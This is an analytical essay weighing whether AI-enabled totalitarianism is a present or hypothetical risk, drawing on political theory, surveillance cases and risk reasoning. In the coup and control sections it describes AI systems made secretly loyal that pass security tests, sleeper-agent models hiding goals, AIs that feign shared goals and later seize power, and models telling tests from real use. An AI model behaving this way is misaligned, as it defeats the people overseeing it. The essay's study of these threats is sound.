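# Is AI-led totalitarianism a present risk or a hypothetical one? The arguments on each side

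## What totalitarianism is and what AI would add to it

AI-led totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that depends on artificial intelligence to control people, whether humans or AI systems give the orders. Writers disagree about whether it is a present risk or a hypothetical one. Magda Romanska thinks societies are already close to it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial Intelligence, Totalitarianism, and the Future of Cognitive Liberty* (2025). Kai Strittmatter, a foreign correspondent who wrote a book on Chinese surveillance, says in Literary Hub's *Kai Strittmatter on Life in China's Surveillance State* that totalitarianism is returning in China. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) claim more modestly in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI-enabled authoritarianism is "a current risk". On the other side, *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum,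 takes the danger seriously but argues that the path to it "involves multiple unlikely steps". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls forecasts of superintelligent machines speculative and wants governments to deal first with harms they can already observe, including the concentration of computing power in a few firms. If the risk is present, governments have reason to restrict police and security systems now, before officials connect more databases to them. If it is hypothetical, it has to compete for attention and money with harms that people already suffer, and research may be a better response than prohibition.

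### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Totalitarianism is a form of rule that claims control over all of social life, including private life and belief, and allows no independent organisations. Scholars based the concept on what Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union seemed to have in common, and have argued about it ever since. In *Totalitarianism*, Forti (2017) ranks the term among the most misused in politics.

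Hannah Arendt, the political theorist whose *The Origins of Totalitarianism* appeared in 1951, defined totalitarianism by its goal of "the permanent domination of each single individual in each and every sphere of life" (quoted in Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes*). On Brooker's account of her theory, ideology gives the regime a reason to organise the whole of life, because the regime wants to transform human nature, and it also dominates people from within, through their beliefs. In *Ideology and Terror*, a 1953 essay she later added to *Origins*, Arendt wrote that totalitarian governments, once in power, destroyed the country's social, legal and political traditions and turned classes into masses, so that people lost the groups through which they might have acted together.

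Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski took a more practical approach in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy*, which first appeared in 1956. They drew up a list of features that anyone could hold against a real country. In the second edition, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965) gave it as follows:

1. an elaborate ideology that covers everything and promises a perfected world
2. a single mass party, typically under one man
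3. a system of terror, physical or psychological, which the party or the secret police carries out
4. near-complete control of the means of mass communication
5. near-complete control of weapons
6. central direction of the economy

Friedrich and Brzezinski thought that reliance on modern technology set totalitarian dictatorship apart from older autocracies, and they described the control of communication as "technologically conditioned". Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that Friedrich and Brzezinski never specified when a regime meets one of their six features, or whether the features are necessary conditions or only typical ones.

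Authoritarian rule suppresses political opposition but leaves parts of social and economic life alone. The usual criterion for distinguishing it from totalitarian rule comes from Juan Linz, who wrote in 1964 that Spain under Franco had "limited pluralism". A church or a business association could run its own affairs as long as it did not compete for power. Totalitarian rule does not allow this, so the practical test for it is whether the rulers run every sizeable organisation.

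Definitions also differ on whether totalitarian rule has to succeed. RealClearBooks' *Life in China's Surveillance State* (2019) cites the historian Robert Conquest, for whom a totalitarian state recognises no limits to its authority and tries to extend it as far as it can. The EA Forum's entry on totalitarianism instead describes a government that "exercises virtually complete control over every aspect of individual life". Probably no government has ever managed that. A regime can claim total control with only typewriters and paid informers, but AI could change how much control it actually achieves.

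### East Germany, China and the surveilled democracies

East Germany fits the six features closely. The Socialist Unity Party held power throughout, Marxism-Leninism was official doctrine, the state planned the economy, and the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) kept informers in workplaces and families. But West German television reached most of the country, which greatly weakened the state's control of communication. The Protestant churches also kept their own organisation, which sheltered opposition groups in the 1980s, so by Linz's criterion a little pluralism survived.

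The Stasi needed an enormous amount of labour because people had to listen to the tapes and write up the files. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay that Diendan reposted, argues that AI removes much of this labour cost because software can track messages, posts and movements, and that citizens who assume they are being tracked change their behaviour unprompted. The saving is plausible, but the argument also depends heavily on how much people censor themselves, which is an empirical question.

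China is hard to classify, and people who know the country well disagree about it. Strittmatter says that the word "totalitarian" was nonsense for the decades after Mao, when China was a dictatorship with a civil society, but that it now fits again. The China scholar David Shambaugh calls the period since 2012 a "neo-totalitarian era". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Totalism and State-Society Relations in China* examines that label and includes some evidence for it. State security authorities warned people not to comment critically on the economy. A Tsinghua University professor, trying to disprove his students' claims that police were detaining people at a protest site, took photographs there and was detained himself.

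But other evidence in the same article suggests that some independence survives. A chat group of nearly 500 people, mostly liberal scholars, journalists and entrepreneurs, has been banned sixteen times and has come back under a new name each time. After a newspaper reported the arrest of a retired official who had exposed a corrupt party boss, the public protested and the local government dropped the case. The zero-Covid policy, which extended the state's reach to its extreme, collapsed after the largest demonstrations in decades. These are one observer's anecdotes from around the start of 2024, so they cannot show how common such independence is.

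The Council's article prefers a distinction drawn by the political scientist Tang Tsou, who thought that "totalitarianism" conflates the type of regime with the state's reach into society. He proposed the word "totalism" for the reach alone. The distinction is useful because the state's reach can change while the regime stays the same, and it can differ between regions. In Xinjiang, according to Sania and colleagues, the police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) pools biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, and officials can also record a person's donations to a mosque in it. This reaches much deeper into private life and belief than anything the members of the chat group describe. The Chinese government justifies the platform on security grounds and calls its political system a "whole-process people's democracy".

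The United States and Britain use surveillance cameras widely, but this does not by itself make them totalitarian under Friedrich and Brzezinski's definition. Flock Safety, a private American company, supplies licence-plate readers in more than 6,000 US cities, with links to federal databases. Thirteen British police forces use vans with live face recognition, under a patchwork of recommendations instead of dedicated regulation. The justification in both countries is public safety. Surveillance is not one of the definition's six features (terror is the nearest), and neither country has a compulsory ideology, a single party or a monopoly of communication.

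Sania and colleagues would answer that the type of regime is the wrong thing to look at. They treat authoritarianism as a set of practices, and when they compared six AI systems in six countries, they found features that enable those practices, such as wide data-sharing and weak oversight, in democracies and autocracies alike. But they left the features that restrain authoritarian practice for later work, so the comparison doesn't measure how much courts, elections and a free press offset the enabling features. One of their cases suggests that the restraints have some effect. Amsterdam built a program called SlimmeCheck to pick out welfare applications for fraud checks. Its developers found that it was more likely to flag non-Dutch citizens wrongly, and the city shut it down after a series of bias audits.

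### The kinds of AI involved

Face recognition starts with software that finds a face in an image. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then turns the face into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person give nearly the same list and photographs of different people give lists that are far apart. To identify a passer-by, the system compares her list with those on a watchlist and reports a match when the distance falls below a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a looser one catches more of the people the police want but also produces more false positives, or people wrongly marked as matches. Moscow introduced its system, Sfera, as a modern way to pay on the metro. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests.

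To predict behaviour, a program takes records of past cases with known outcomes, finds which characteristics went together with those outcomes, and gives each new person a score. More records give a fuller picture, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how data mining combines a person's purchases, social media and internet use to show their habits and preferences. Some systems described as predictive are simpler. The cameras in Xinjiang use advanced computer vision, but investigators found that the IJOP marks people for detention using simple hand-written rules, not a learned model. Some of what people call AI repression is therefore ordinary database work with better sensors.

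Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions about a text or write a new one. Earlier systems for intercepting communications were much cruder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of Echelon, a US government system that sifted telephone, email, fax and telex traffic with translation, speech recognition and keyword search. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a Beijing taxi driver who criticised the government in front of his car's recording devices, then ended sarcastically with "firmly support the leadership of the Party". A keyword filter would miss the irony and could well classify him as loyal. An official with a language model can ask it whether the whole conversation is critical of the government, although the answer may still be wrong. The same model can also write as much propaganda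 as the official wants.

Agents are AI systems, now usually language models, that can use tools such as a browser or a database. The model receives a goal, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again until the task is done. Face recognition and scoring give officials information, but somebody must still act on it. An agent could do some of the acting, which matters for a regime that depends on the obedience of thousands of clerks and policemen.

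### What "AI-led" can mean

In the weakest sense of "AI-led totalitarianism", AI helps a regime do what it already does. Sania and colleagues have this in mind when they say that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices but extend their reach, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. This does not require a very capable model. The common label is "digital authoritarianism", which some writers reserve for authoritarian governments that use digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people, and others apply to any government that does so. Most people who speak of a present risk mean this kind of help, as does *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, which says that authoritarian actors "already enjoy a 'power surplus'". This claim has better evidence than any other in the dispute, but the evidence is mostly about authoritarian rule, and cheaper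 policing does not by itself make an authoritarian regime totalitarian.

A stronger claim is that AI makes possible a degree of control that no earlier ruler could achieve. Diplomatic Courier's *Life in China's Surveillance State* argues that the Soviet Union wanted to remake its citizens but lacked the technology, which the Chinese Communist Party now has. The political scientist Larry Diamond calls something similar "postmodern totalitarianism". Diamond (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, says only that AI and other digital advances have the "potential" to fuel it, and uses China's surveillance projects as his illustration. Figueredo Rodríquez (2022), in *To free or not to free*, objects that Diamond puts too much weight on authoritarian states when democratic politicians use the same tools. Private firms use them too, though Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism",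 regards corporate power over behaviour as different in kind from totalitarian power.

Romanska's argument also belongs with this stronger claim. She bases it partly on how much Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could infer from a childhood photograph of her, and she asks what happens to people's jobs, votes and marriages if AI can see through them so easily. One photograph is weak evidence. Even if the inferences were accurate, they would amount to control only if somebody with power over her acted on them.

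Writers who worry about the long term make the same claim about the future. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) warns that dictators could use advanced AI to entrench their rule, "perhaps indefinitely". Such an order, known as stable totalitarianism, could hold off rivals, revolt and internal change for a very long time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how good intentions could lead to this outcome. Governments that fear AI-assisted terrorism could adopt intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which would then have the means to stay in charge.

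Finally, "AI-led" can mean that AI systems make the governing decisions themselves. Few of those who warn of AI-led totalitarianism today mean this, and it is not clear that it would suit a dictator. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because autonomous agents can break the law or undermine the regime, and because automation would increase the number of redundant and disaffected citizens.

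Yet when the best-known sceptics use the word "speculative", they usually mean machines that escape human control. El Louadi classes misaligned superintelligence and AI that improves itself without human help as speculative. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) direct their criticism at artificial general intelligence and at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Neither work argues that state surveillance is imaginary. El Louadi lists power concentration as observable, though he means the power of technology companies.

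## What it means to call a risk present rather than hypothetical

Disputes about AI are often about when a danger will arrive, and the two sides can badly misread each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give an example in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect such machines soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on the machines arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as mostly about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to help.

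Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how large. Treating these as one distinction hides cases that mix the two terms. A system already in use, for instance, may have very long-lasting effects if it changes what people regard as private. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that "near-term" is inaccurate for problems such as discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future. "Present" is just as ambiguous when people apply it to AI-led totalitarianism.

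### Four senses of "present"

Someone who calls a risk present may mean any of these:

1. The harm is occurring.
2. The process that leads to the harm has begun.
3. The harm could happen within a few years.
4. The harm is distant, but decisions taken now settle whether it happens.

A claim that harm is already occurring can be checked by identifying the victims and what happened to them. A claim that a process leading to harm has begun is harder to check, because it includes a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI systems could come to provide most economic value and do most of the work of government, until citizens find themselves in "a novel form of totalitarian system". Officials visibly use more AI than they did ten years ago, but whether this is the start of that process depends on a theory of how it leads to totalitarianism, since the same change might just improve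 public services.

A claim that the harm could happen within a few years means little without a probability, or at least a comparison with other dangers, because almost anything could happen in that time. Anyone who argues that decisions made now settle a distant outcome has to show that the effects of those decisions will last and that later governments could not undo them without excessive expense or difficulty. The second is usually harder to show, because governments often repeal laws and scrap equipment.

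A risk is hypothetical if its causal path includes steps that nobody has yet observed. Such a risk cannot be a harm already occurring, but it can be present in any of the other senses. Suppose a democratic government builds a national database of faces for passports and keeps the pictures indefinitely. Nobody has suffered political repression because of it, but a later government that wanted to repress people would inherit it. The risk is present because a decision made now may determine whether that repression happens, and it is hypothetical because the repressive government doesn't exist.

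*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also treats AI that already exists as a possible contributor to a catastrophe that has not happened. It supports this forecast with an observed trend, citing Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster, and to more countries, than experts had commonly understood.

### Hazard, exposure and harm

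Specialists in natural disasters have a vocabulary that helps here. A hazard is a process or activity that may cause harm, such as a river that floods. Exposure means that people or property are in its way, and vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to hurt. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, which follows the United Nations' terminology, combines them in a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

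Because the factors multiply, a hazard where nobody is exposed carries no risk. Harm is the damage that people actually suffer.

With face recognition, the hazard is the police's ability to identify people in a crowd. People who walk past the cameras are exposed. They are vulnerable if they can lose their job or their liberty for attending a protest and no court will help them. Harm occurs when police detain somebody for protesting, or when somebody stays at home out of fear. These factors are not independent, because police choose their targets and people change their habits to avoid the police. The formula therefore fits repression less well than it fits floods, and is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

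The vocabulary also makes "present risk" sound slightly odd. The Southern African Development Community's page *Risk components* describes risk as forward-looking, in contrast to a present situation or a past event. A man whom the police have already arrested has suffered a harm. The risk is that they will arrest him again, or arrest his friends. Much of what people call a present risk is either a harm or a hazard.

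The same applies to those who worry about monopoly. El Louadi's table of AI risks has separate columns for the state of the evidence and the timing of each risk. He classes power concentration as "quantified" and "ongoing" because four firms control 90% of computing power. That figure, if correct, measures a hazard. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how control of computing, data and models can make workers, smaller firms and governments dependent on a few companies, but adds that none of this establishes that those companies inevitably violate rights.

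El Louadi also lists "300M+ jobs at risk" among the observable harms, although jobs at risk are not yet lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI.

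### Evidence that it has happened and evidence that it could

Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks that researchers have to study through modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Manipulation falls partly into each group. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as content written by humans, so a propagandist could clearly use it. Yet Bengio and colleagues found that it was not widely used to manipulate people in the real world. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI could manipulate the public, despite the small number of real cases, but they don't show that it is doing so now.

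It is less obvious how much it should count that something has never happened. El Louadi, writing in November 2025, considers the reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He answers that sixty years without a machine that keeps improving itself should make people revise their probabilities towards scepticism. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supports him up to a point:

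new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing nothing if the theory is true ÷ chance of seeing nothing if it is false)

If a theory predicted that an event would probably have happened by now and it hasn't, the theory loses credibility. If it predicted the event only once machines reached a level they have not yet reached, decades without the event were about as likely whether the theory was true or false, so they barely change the odds that it is true. The same reasoning applies to a world dictatorship that depends on AI. History has no example of one, but for nearly all of history there was no AI to depend on. The failure of history's many attempts at conquest is still some evidence against the parts of the path to such a dictatorship that don't need AI.

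### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to make decisions about AI before good evidence exists, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may get stuck with ineffective or harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. Leading AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Developers also keep much of what they know about their systems private.

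The review concerns general-purpose AI, and this edition does not cover privacy, so most state surveillance falls outside it. The dilemma still applies to surveillance, and in one respect it is worse there. A government can compel a company to disclose evidence it withholds, but when the government runs the surveillance itself, it controls the evidence of its own abuses.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and works perfectly, and that without it there is a 5% chance of losing 100 units. Acting now costs 1 for certain. Someone who waits pays 1 if the danger is real and a warning comes in time, and loses 100 if the danger is real and no warning comes. If *w* is the chance that a real danger gives a timely warning, the expected cost of waiting is

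0.05 × [*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 100]

If the chance of disaster is 5%, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now only if *w*, the chance of a warning, is above about 0.81. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss from waiting is no higher than from acting now, even when *w* is zero. So two people can agree on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, and still disagree about acting now because only one of them expects a warning.

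### Three cases

If a city's police use face recognition at protests and have used the matches to detain people for protesting, as reports say they did in Moscow, the harm is occurring. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* refers to this kind of case when it claims that city-wide face recognition and similar systems "now amplify authoritarian power". Studies of actual repression can test that claim.

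In a city where the police search only for suspects in violent crimes and delete every other face, the hazard exists but nobody has suffered political repression. The council might still want to act now, because rules on who may search the footage are probably easier to write before the police depend on it. It should not assume that democracy is enough protection, since Feldstein found that even democracies with robust oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. The cameras alone do not amount to totalitarian rule in either city.

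The sources cited here are not evidence that China's Social Credit System scores every citizen's political loyalty, though people often believe it does. Sania and colleagues describe the system as collecting and classifying large amounts of data to score behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is more tentative and uses a social credit system to illustrate how joining up data "could enable" unprecedented state control. The Chinese government's 2014 plan presents the system as a way to encourage honesty in business, public administration and the courts.

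The case that the process has begun is stronger, because the police platform in Xinjiang already marks people for detention. To turn that platform into a national loyalty score, the state would have to extend it to the whole country, attach rewards and punishments to the result, and find a measure of loyalty that people couldn't fake. A determined state could perhaps build such a system within a few years, though it might be inaccurate. Whether any government will choose to build one is a political question that knowledge of the technology can't settle.

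No permanent world dictatorship exists, and the obstacles to one are large. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competitors and domestic resistance, and prevent political and social change. People who call the risk present most plausibly mean that decisions made now will determine whether such a regime arises.

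That is a demanding claim. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment; one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Anyone who cites today's data centres or police contracts as evidence must therefore explain why rivals, courts and later governments could not reverse their effects. Bengio and colleagues write only that today's decisions will "shape" the trajectory of AI, which is much easier to defend.

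A further difficulty is that even people living under such a regime could not observe that it was permanent. After a century, they would know only that it had lasted that long.

### When a hypothetical threat becomes a realistic one

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, propose a standard. They ask what would have to happen before extinction by a rogue superintelligent AI stopped being a purely hypothetical threat and deserved to be a global priority. Their answer is a set of "checkpoints", or red flags, along the path:

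- To do without humans, an AI would need a fully automated economy, including the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories that now depend on people.
- To kill on a huge scale, it would need something like autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.
- To do its damage through energy use, it would need far more data centres, and people have to build those.

Richards and colleagues think that each of these would give people a chance to intervene, and they conclude that "we will know in advance" when the threat is becoming credible. They therefore think *w* in the calculation above is high. They also think the probability is low, and compare the risk with an asteroid strike, a known existential risk that societies spend relatively little on because it is improbable.

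Richards and colleagues' standard is about extinction, but it can help assess totalitarianism too. They count mass surveillance and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments as existing risks, so AI-assisted repression already meets the standard. One could draw up similar checkpoints for a permanent world dictatorship from 80,000 Hours' list of obstacles. One checkpoint would be a single state gaining control over its main rivals, and another might be machines replacing most of the soldiers and police who could refuse an order, but neither has happened.

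The main objection is that nobody can observe an irreversible outcome in advance, and observing it afterwards is useless. Checkpoints can address this only for the paths that somebody has thought of. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that much of the danger from AI comes from our inability to predict exactly what the risk is. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could also miss dangerous capabilities. The asteroid comparison is weak on this point, because asteroids have struck before and astronomers can track them.

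A further problem with dictatorship is that a checkpoint is useful only while somebody can still respond to it. Once a regime has eliminated resistance at home, the warning is clear, but the people who might have acted on it are in prison. Useful checkpoints therefore have to come early, when the signs are most ambiguous.

Still, the objection doesn't establish how probable the outcome is. Richards and colleagues compare the argument from huge stakes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the punishment for disbelief would be infinite. If the loss in the calculation above were infinite, waiting would be justified only if a timely warning were certain, and the same would be true of any imaginable catastrophe. People who fear a permanent dictatorship therefore still have to argue that the path to it is plausible. Some steps on that path can be studied separately,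 such as whether surveillance helps regimes survive uprisings.

One practical compromise is the "if-then commitment", which Bengio and colleagues describe as an agreement that specifies what to do once certain conditions are met. For example, a legislature could decide now that police must suspend a face-recognition system if they use it to identify peaceful protesters. This avoids some of the drawbacks of acting early, but only if an independent body can find out how the police use the system and the police will obey the order to stop.

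The table matches the main claims in the dispute with the sense of "present" that each one needs.

| Claim | Sense needed | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI already strengthens authoritarian practices (Sania and colleagues; *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*) | The harm is occurring | That AI adds to what police could do without it |
| Reliance on AI could end in a totalitarian state (*Gradual Disempowerment*) | The process has begun | That today's use of AI leads there and not somewhere better |
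| Societies are already close to AI-led totalitarianism (Romanska) | It could happen within a few years | A probability, and how accurate inferences about people become control over them |
| Stable totalitarianism is worth working on today (80,000 Hours) | Decisions taken now settle it | That later correction would fail or come too late |
| AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term (*Algorithmic A-Legality*) | None, since it is a forecast | That regimes could not adapt |
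| Concentrated power in the technology industry is a nearer danger than superintelligence (El Louadi) | The harm is occurring | That concentration has damaged people, not only that it exists |

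## The argument that AI could make totalitarian rule possible and lasting

Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the best known of them had fallen or changed greatly within a few decades. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Caplan (2008) asked whether they ended by luck. If such regimes always end quickly, he reasoned, they probably don't count as a global catastrophic risk. If they ended by accident, a later ruler could learn from their mistakes and last much longer. He thought most of the history pointed to accident.

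Other writers have since added AI to this history. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Past totalitarian rulers needed many people to cooperate, knew too little about what their subjects thought, could not control who came after them, and had rivals abroad.
2. AI could weaken each of these limits.
3. Somebody with the power to use AI in this way would do so.
4. The resulting order could entrench itself, so that revolt, rivals and changes of leader no longer threatened it.

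If all four are true, stable totalitarianism is possible, though not necessarily likely. Caplan would dispute parts of the first two.

### Why past regimes ended

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler had no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers, and loyal party members were demoralised when their own leadership called Stalin a tyrant. Gorbachev later lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life.

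Caplan argues that these systems fell because new leaders had lost faith in them and no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for them. He thinks the leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. He rejects the explanation that the systems fell because they didn't work, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

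A regime can keep its future leaders from learning about life in free countries by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. The dilemma disappears if no free countries are left. A world government could stagnate without falling behind other countries, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. A handful of totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the last century, because each would only have to keep up with others as stagnant as itself.

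The history provides little evidence for such a general theory. Caplan concedes that the events in the Soviet bloc's collapse were so interconnected that they amount to one observation. He also gives little weight to the ordinary people a regime relies on, and East Germany suggests that they matter. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the security forces did not fire, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. A reformer in Moscow had made this possible, as Caplan's theory predicts. But to stop the march by force, the regime would also have needed armed men in Leipzig who were willing to shoot, and it could not be sure of having them.

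### Soldiers, clerks and the other people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. If AI systems could do all of this work, a ruler would no longer have to win anyone's support. The report describes three routes by which a small group, or even one person, could then seize power.

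One route to totalitarian rule is to make the AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a country facing a powerful rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the military is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first if they conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose their power if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

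The loyalty could also be secret. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company replaces his employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it, and eventually secretly loyal systems pass their security tests and control military equipment.

A few executives and officials could keep the most capable AI systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

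The argument's main weakness as a claim about the present is how much it assumes. Forethought said in April 2025 that the three routes depend on AI much more advanced than existed then, and the two that rely on loyalty also require governments and armies to put AI in important positions. Robots are a particular difficulty. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but robots that match people at every task still require significant technical progress. To show that secret loyalty is more than speculation, they cite "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Those experiments make it credible that a developer could hide a behaviour in a model, but hiding a political allegiance through several generations of models and then through military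 testing would be much harder.

A ruler would also need the people he wants to replace to help with the change, or at least allow it, and generals and judges can see what a robot army would mean for them. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default and expects pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders benefit from loyal AI long before they think of a coup, because it makes their orders easier to carry out. Competition with a rival can also push an army to buy AI systems before anyone has written proper safeguards. This argument is more convincing for a country at war than for one at peace, where courts and legislators would have years to object.

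A successful coup would not by itself be totalitarian, since most military dictators have been content to hold office and suppress their opponents. But a ruler who no longer needs people can ignore what they will tolerate, and Forethought warns that such a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him to power. He would still have to trust his AI systems, which might later seize power themselves if they had only pretended to share his goals.

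### Amodei's four tools of control

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a broader list of what a ruler could do with AI. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the same point about cooperation, that autocrats now need human beings to carry out their orders and that human beings often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He then names four tools that worry him most:

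- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and could also follow every citizen around.
- **AI surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- **AI propaganda.** A personal AI agent that came to know someone over years could shape all of that person's opinions.
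- **Strategic decision-making.** AI could advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and the economy, as a "virtual Bismarck", and work out how best to use the other tools.

Amodei is describing what he calls "powerful AI", not current products. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further, and he wrote that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" about the dangers in the essay.

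The evidence for the four is uneven. Drones already fight in Ukraine, though Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. For propaganda, he cites "AI psychosis" and people who treat chatbots as girlfriends, which suggests that AI can have a strong psychological influence on some users. But those users chose to talk to the machine and presumably trusted it. A citizen who knows that the secret police supply his AI companion has good reason to be guarded. These cases are therefore weak evidence for Amodei's claim that much stronger models could brainwash most people into any ideology.

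None of the four tools is designed to solve the problem of succession, which Caplan thinks matters most. Propaganda could help if the regime aimed it at its own future leaders, but Amodei is thinking mainly of propaganda aimed at the public.

### What it would cost to read everyone's conversations

Surveillance is the tool whose labor needs are easiest to estimate. East Germany had about 16 million people. The usual figures for the Stasi in 1989 are about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, or one staff member for roughly every 175 people and one informant for every 85.

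If each of the 16 million people spoke or wrote 10,000 words a day, the state would have to read 160 billion words a day to cover everything. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the state would need about 1.3 million full-time readers, or one person in twelve. The entire Stasi staff, doing nothing but reading, would have covered about 7% of the total.

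A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Three words of English make about four tokens (German tends to need more). If *p* is the price in dollars of having a model read a million tokens, the yearly cost is

16 million people × 10,000 words × 4/3 tokens per word × 365 days × *p* / 1 million ≈ $78 million × *p*

Prices vary a great deal between models, so the table uses three round numbers for illustration. They are not any company's actual prices.

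| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per year | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $8 million | $0.49 |
| $1 | $78 million | $4.87 |
| $10 | $780 million | $48.70 |

If we also assume that each Stasi employee would cost $40,000 a year at today's prices, a staff of 91,000 would cost $3.6 billion a year. Even at $10 per million tokens, processing everything with the model would cost about a fifth of that.

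The calculation leaves out most of what a secret police force has to do. The state would first have to obtain what people write and say. Messages may be encrypted, and capturing speech would require microphones nearly everywhere, transcription software, and a way to identify speakers. Amodei thinks, however, that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale, and that the difficulty until now has been sorting through so much material.

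The police would then have to act on the results. If the model marked only 1% of people, the police would have 160,000 cases to look into each day, nearly two for each member of the Stasi's staff, and many would be mistakes. People would also learn to talk differently to avoid being marked. Besides listening, informants steered opposition groups, spread rumours and made friends distrust each other. A model that only reads can't do any of this, though an agent posing as a friend online might do some of it.

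Caplan's more basic objection is that better surveillance would make dissidents easier to find but probably wouldn't make totalitarian rule last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin could already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand people a year, and the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. East Germany, for example, had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history and still collapsed.

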